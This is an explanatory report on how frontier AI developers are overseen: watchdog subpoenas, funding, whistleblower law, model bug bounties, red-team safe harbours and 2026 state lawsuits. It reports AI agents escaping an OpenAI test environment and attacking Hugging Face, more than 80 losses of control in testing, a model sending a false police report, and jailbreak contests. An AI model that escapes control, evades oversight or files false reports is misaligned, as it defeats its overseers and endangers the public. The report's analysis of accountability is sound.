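In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, which had helped sponsor SB 53. The subpoenas were part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI asked, among other things, who funded the groups and what they had said to others about its plan to restructure as a more conventional company.

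OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. The brief is a reasonable basis for asking Encode about Musk, but a weaker one for asking the Midas Project, which had taken no part in the case, or for asking either group about all its donors. Both groups said Musk didn't fund them.

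Answering a broad subpoena can take a small group weeks and leave it with legal fees. Johnston has said insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project against claims over what it published. For a group that mostly publishes criticism of rich companies, losing insurance could be worse than losing a grant. A shared legal defence fund would probably protect several watchdogs for less than they would spend hiring lawyers separately.

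### Money for watchdogs and money for politics

Ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar, have pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, the largest fund for public-interest work on AI. The AI industry spends its political money on lobbying and on super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The published totals are hard to compare because some are pledges and others are a single year's spending.

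| Source of money | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Pledge from October 2025, to be spent over five years |
| OpenAI's People-First AI Fund | $50 million | Pledge from 2025 for grants to non-profits and community groups |
| Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules | More than $100 million | Commitments at its launch in August 2025 |
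| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards | $20 million | Single donation in February 2026 |
| Meta's federal lobbying | About $26 million | Spending in 2025, on all subjects |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's federal lobbying | About $3 million each | Spending in 2025 |

Only part of Humanity AI's roughly $100 million a year can go to overseeing AI developers, so it matches the industry less closely than it seems to. The money also has to cover education, culture, jobs and democracy, and most grantees will not examine developers' system cards. If 5% went to groups that scrutinise frontier developers, they would get $5 million a year, slightly less than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying.

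The industry is also divided over regulation. Leading the Future's early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of regulation and supported SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Anthropic's money may well lead to better laws, but a watchdog that relied on it would find it awkward to investigate the company. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees would also suit watchdogs, if they could raise enough money elsewhere. Doing so is harder for a small campaign group than for METR, because many foundations are wary of funding attacks on named companies.

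### Employees who report their own company

A watchdog can notice that a risk assessment is missing, but an employee may know why. Employees may also be the only people who see what happens in a test before release, though even they may see less than they used to. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests.

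OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after signing the White House accord, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for METR during its investigation. He said that "talking to METR" was his job, and that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Another, Mikita Balesni, had worked on an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning understandable. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The third, Jasmine Wang, said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

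OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI published no details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, but the timing was bad for a company that had just promised to work with outside evaluators. Colleagues who don't know the facts either may decide it's safer to tell METR less. METR could then lose useful information even if every firing was justified.

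#### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 bans retaliation against certain employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, even if they turn out to be wrong. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to the company's officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Receiving a written warning makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

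The protection has some large gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors before passing the bill. The list of people to whom employees can safely report doesn't include independent evaluators, journalists or watchdogs. If Korbak's account is right, SB 53 may not have protected his conversations with METR. Adding approved evaluators to the list would cost nothing, although developers would want them to have a duty of confidentiality.

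Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but they can win only a court order and their lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The order might give them their job back, but returning to a company you have reported is unpleasant, and many people would rather have compensation.

#### Protection and payment

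Most AI whistleblower laws and proposals try to keep employees from being worse off for reporting a fault, but don't pay them a reward. The SEC runs the main American programme that pays whistleblowers.

| Law or proposal | Protection from retaliation | Reward for a successful report |
|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower programme | Yes | 10–30% of the penalties collected, if the case brings penalties above $1 million |
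| SB 53 | Yes, for some safety staff | None |
| EU whistleblower rules, which have covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes, including contractors | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025 | Yes, with double back pay for people wrongly fired | None |

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. By September 2024 the programme had paid more than $2 billion to over 400 people, including one award of $279 million. The money comes from a fund filled by penalties, so taxpayers don't pay for it. Employees can report internally first and still qualify, as long as they go to the SEC within 120 days. Without this rule, rewards could encourage people to bypass colleagues who could fix the fault quickly.

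There is some evidence that rewards work. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can get a share of the money it recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, however. For example, its frauds may be easier for ordinary staff to see. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee later compared companies newly exposed to rewards in 2010 with companies already exposed to similar rewards under state laws. They estimated that the SEC programme reduced accounting fraud by 12–22%. This is better evidence for the SEC programme because it measures whether companies behaved better, not just who reported them.

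Rewards also bring in many useless reports. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. An AI regulator offering rewards would need staff to sort through the tips, and most of the overseers described so far are short of staff.

#### A share of what?

A percentage reward is only as good as the penalty behind it. Suppose that reporting a fault costs an employee $2 million in lost pay and shares, that there is a one in five chance the report leads to a penalty, and that the reward is 20% of that penalty. Reporting pays off financially only if the penalty is above

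$2 million ÷ (0.2 × 0.2) = $50 million.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A whistleblower who received 20% of that would get $200,000, about what the average Anthropic employee costs the company in two months. A single violation wouldn't qualify for a reward under the SEC's rules, which require penalties above $1 million. California could add rewards to SB 53, but they would achieve little unless it also raised the penalties.

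The EU has the opposite problem, with large fines and no rewards. A reward of even 1% of a €600 million fine would be €6 million, enough to make up for several years of a whistleblower's lost pay.

Some people report faults without any reward, as the three researchers at OpenAI arguably did when they published their concerns. An employee may already be able to get an SEC reward for reporting that a developer lied to investors about safety. Since Anthropic's stock-market filing, its statements about risk are also statements to investors, which makes this reward more relevant. But the SEC would have nothing to punish if a developer truthfully told investors that its models are dangerous.

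### Bug bounties

Software companies have long paid bug bounties to outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. OpenAI started a programme in 2023 with payments of up to $20,000 and raised the maximum to $100,000 in 2025. The programme covered flaws in OpenAI's websites and software, such as a way to read another customer's data, but not ways of getting a model to say something dangerous.

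Developers have run separate and less generous programmes for faults in the models themselves. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 that year for similar "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions. The average Anthropic employee costs the company about $25,000 a week. In March 2026 OpenAI added a public programme for some other safety faults, such as tricking an AI agent into leaking a user's data, but still excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

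Contests give a developer a lot of testing for its money. In an Anthropic contest in early 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking a new set of safeguards, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. That is about $15 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and most participants got nothing. People take part partly for fun or reputation, so the low pay doesn't mean the tests were poor. But few people could make a living from these contests, and someone able to find a very dangerous flaw may have better-paid work.

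A more basic limitation of bounties is that the developer chooses what to pay for. Outsiders can attack a finished product, but they can't see models the company uses only internally. No bounty hunter could have tested the environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. A developer could also leave an embarrassing subject out of the programme, so nobody would be paid for looking into it.

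The developer often controls publication as well. OpenAI vetted applicants for the biology contest and made participants sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Secrecy makes sense for a prompt that could help someone make a weapon, but less so for the fact that someone got past the model's safeguards or for how long the company took to fix the flaw. In the inspection formula, a secret bounty raises the chance that someone finds a fault, but not the chance that anyone outside the company hears about it.

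### Legal protection for outside testers

People who test models without an invitation may be breaking the company's terms of use. The company could close their accounts or, in theory, sue them. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and a large group of co-authors proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would make two promises to people doing safety research in good faith:

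1. They wouldn't take legal action, as long as the researcher followed ordinary rules for disclosing flaws.
2. They wouldn't suspend the researcher's account for the testing, and would offer an independent appeal if they did.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and his co-authors suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance. The developer then wouldn't have to guess who was genuine and couldn't favour friendly researchers. The legal promise is easier to make, because a court would look at what the person had done, and someone who had used a flaw to hurt people would get no protection.

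In 2025 Longpre and another large group went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, and wanted every developer to accept reports about a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for the people who sent them. They also proposed a coordination centre to pass reports on to other developers, which would be valuable because a trick that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models too. If a tester reports the trick only to OpenAI and then has to keep quiet, users of the other companies' models remain exposed.

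The legal promises would cost developers almost nothing, but the centre would need staff who could judge which reports were serious. It would also need a rule for publishing flaws. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A set deadline would suit many AI flaws, but it wouldn't suit quite a few others that no developer knows how to fix. For these, the centre could describe the flaw without publishing the prompt that exploits it.

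### SB 53 in court

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the state's attorney general to sue for penalties under SB 53. The Midas Project can complain about OpenAI, but it can't sue the company for breaking this law. The penalties are also small. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The maximum for three violations, $3 million, equals about 45 minutes of OpenAI's spending at its 2025 rate. The state might count each missing tier for each model separately, but the maximum for 12 violations would still be only $12 million.

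SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition is narrow. It covers cases where the theft of a model or a loss of control injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported anything on that scale from the attack on Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack might fit that category, but OpenAI would have many grounds to dispute it.

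Even when developers report an incident, the law exempts the report from public-records requests, so watchdogs can't use it to check the company's public statements.

#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It says OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

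During the state's investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Journalists, researchers and METR had spent months on the subject, and outsiders still knew about only a third of the cases. The state learned the higher figure through its legal power to ask questions, and more money for watchdogs probably wouldn't have uncovered it.

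That power has limits too. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and the complaint says the company responded with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If this account from one side of a lawsuit is accurate, OpenAI evidently preferred a court fight to full disclosure. The complaint lists only eight state lawyers besides Bonta.

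The possible penalty is very uncertain. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. If it found instead that each defendant had misled a million users, the maximum would be $5 billion. California courts have counted generously before. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh, because the courts counted individual brochures and sales contacts.

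Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders to end the practices. An order to contain and monitor agents properly could matter more than the money. But the court would need someone to check that OpenAI was complying, and would probably turn to the same few hundred people who do outside evaluations now.

#### Other lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1. Its case is mostly about harm to people who use ChatGPT, including children. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation and has also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A lawsuit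 against an executive may get more attention inside a company than a fine the company can easily afford. Eight more states sued in October, also over claims that ChatGPT was safe.

Developers don't fund state attorneys general, and a company can't easily win over all of them because there are so many. But voters elect most of them, which gives them a reason to prefer cases that voters will understand. Harm to children and a hacking attack by hundreds of AI agents are easier to explain than a missing risk tier. This may partly explain why the Midas Project's complaints have had less effect, although the attorney general could still act on them.

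Campaign groups have started to sue AI developers themselves. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a court to halt the development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Because the groups can't enforce SB 53, they are using the unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one developer, including a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police.

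The groups are asking for a court order rather than penalties, which private plaintiffs can't get under that law. A judge seems unlikely to freeze most of an industry over incidents that have so far caused limited damage. But if the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the groups could demand internal documents from all five developers, much as OpenAI demanded them from the Midas Project.
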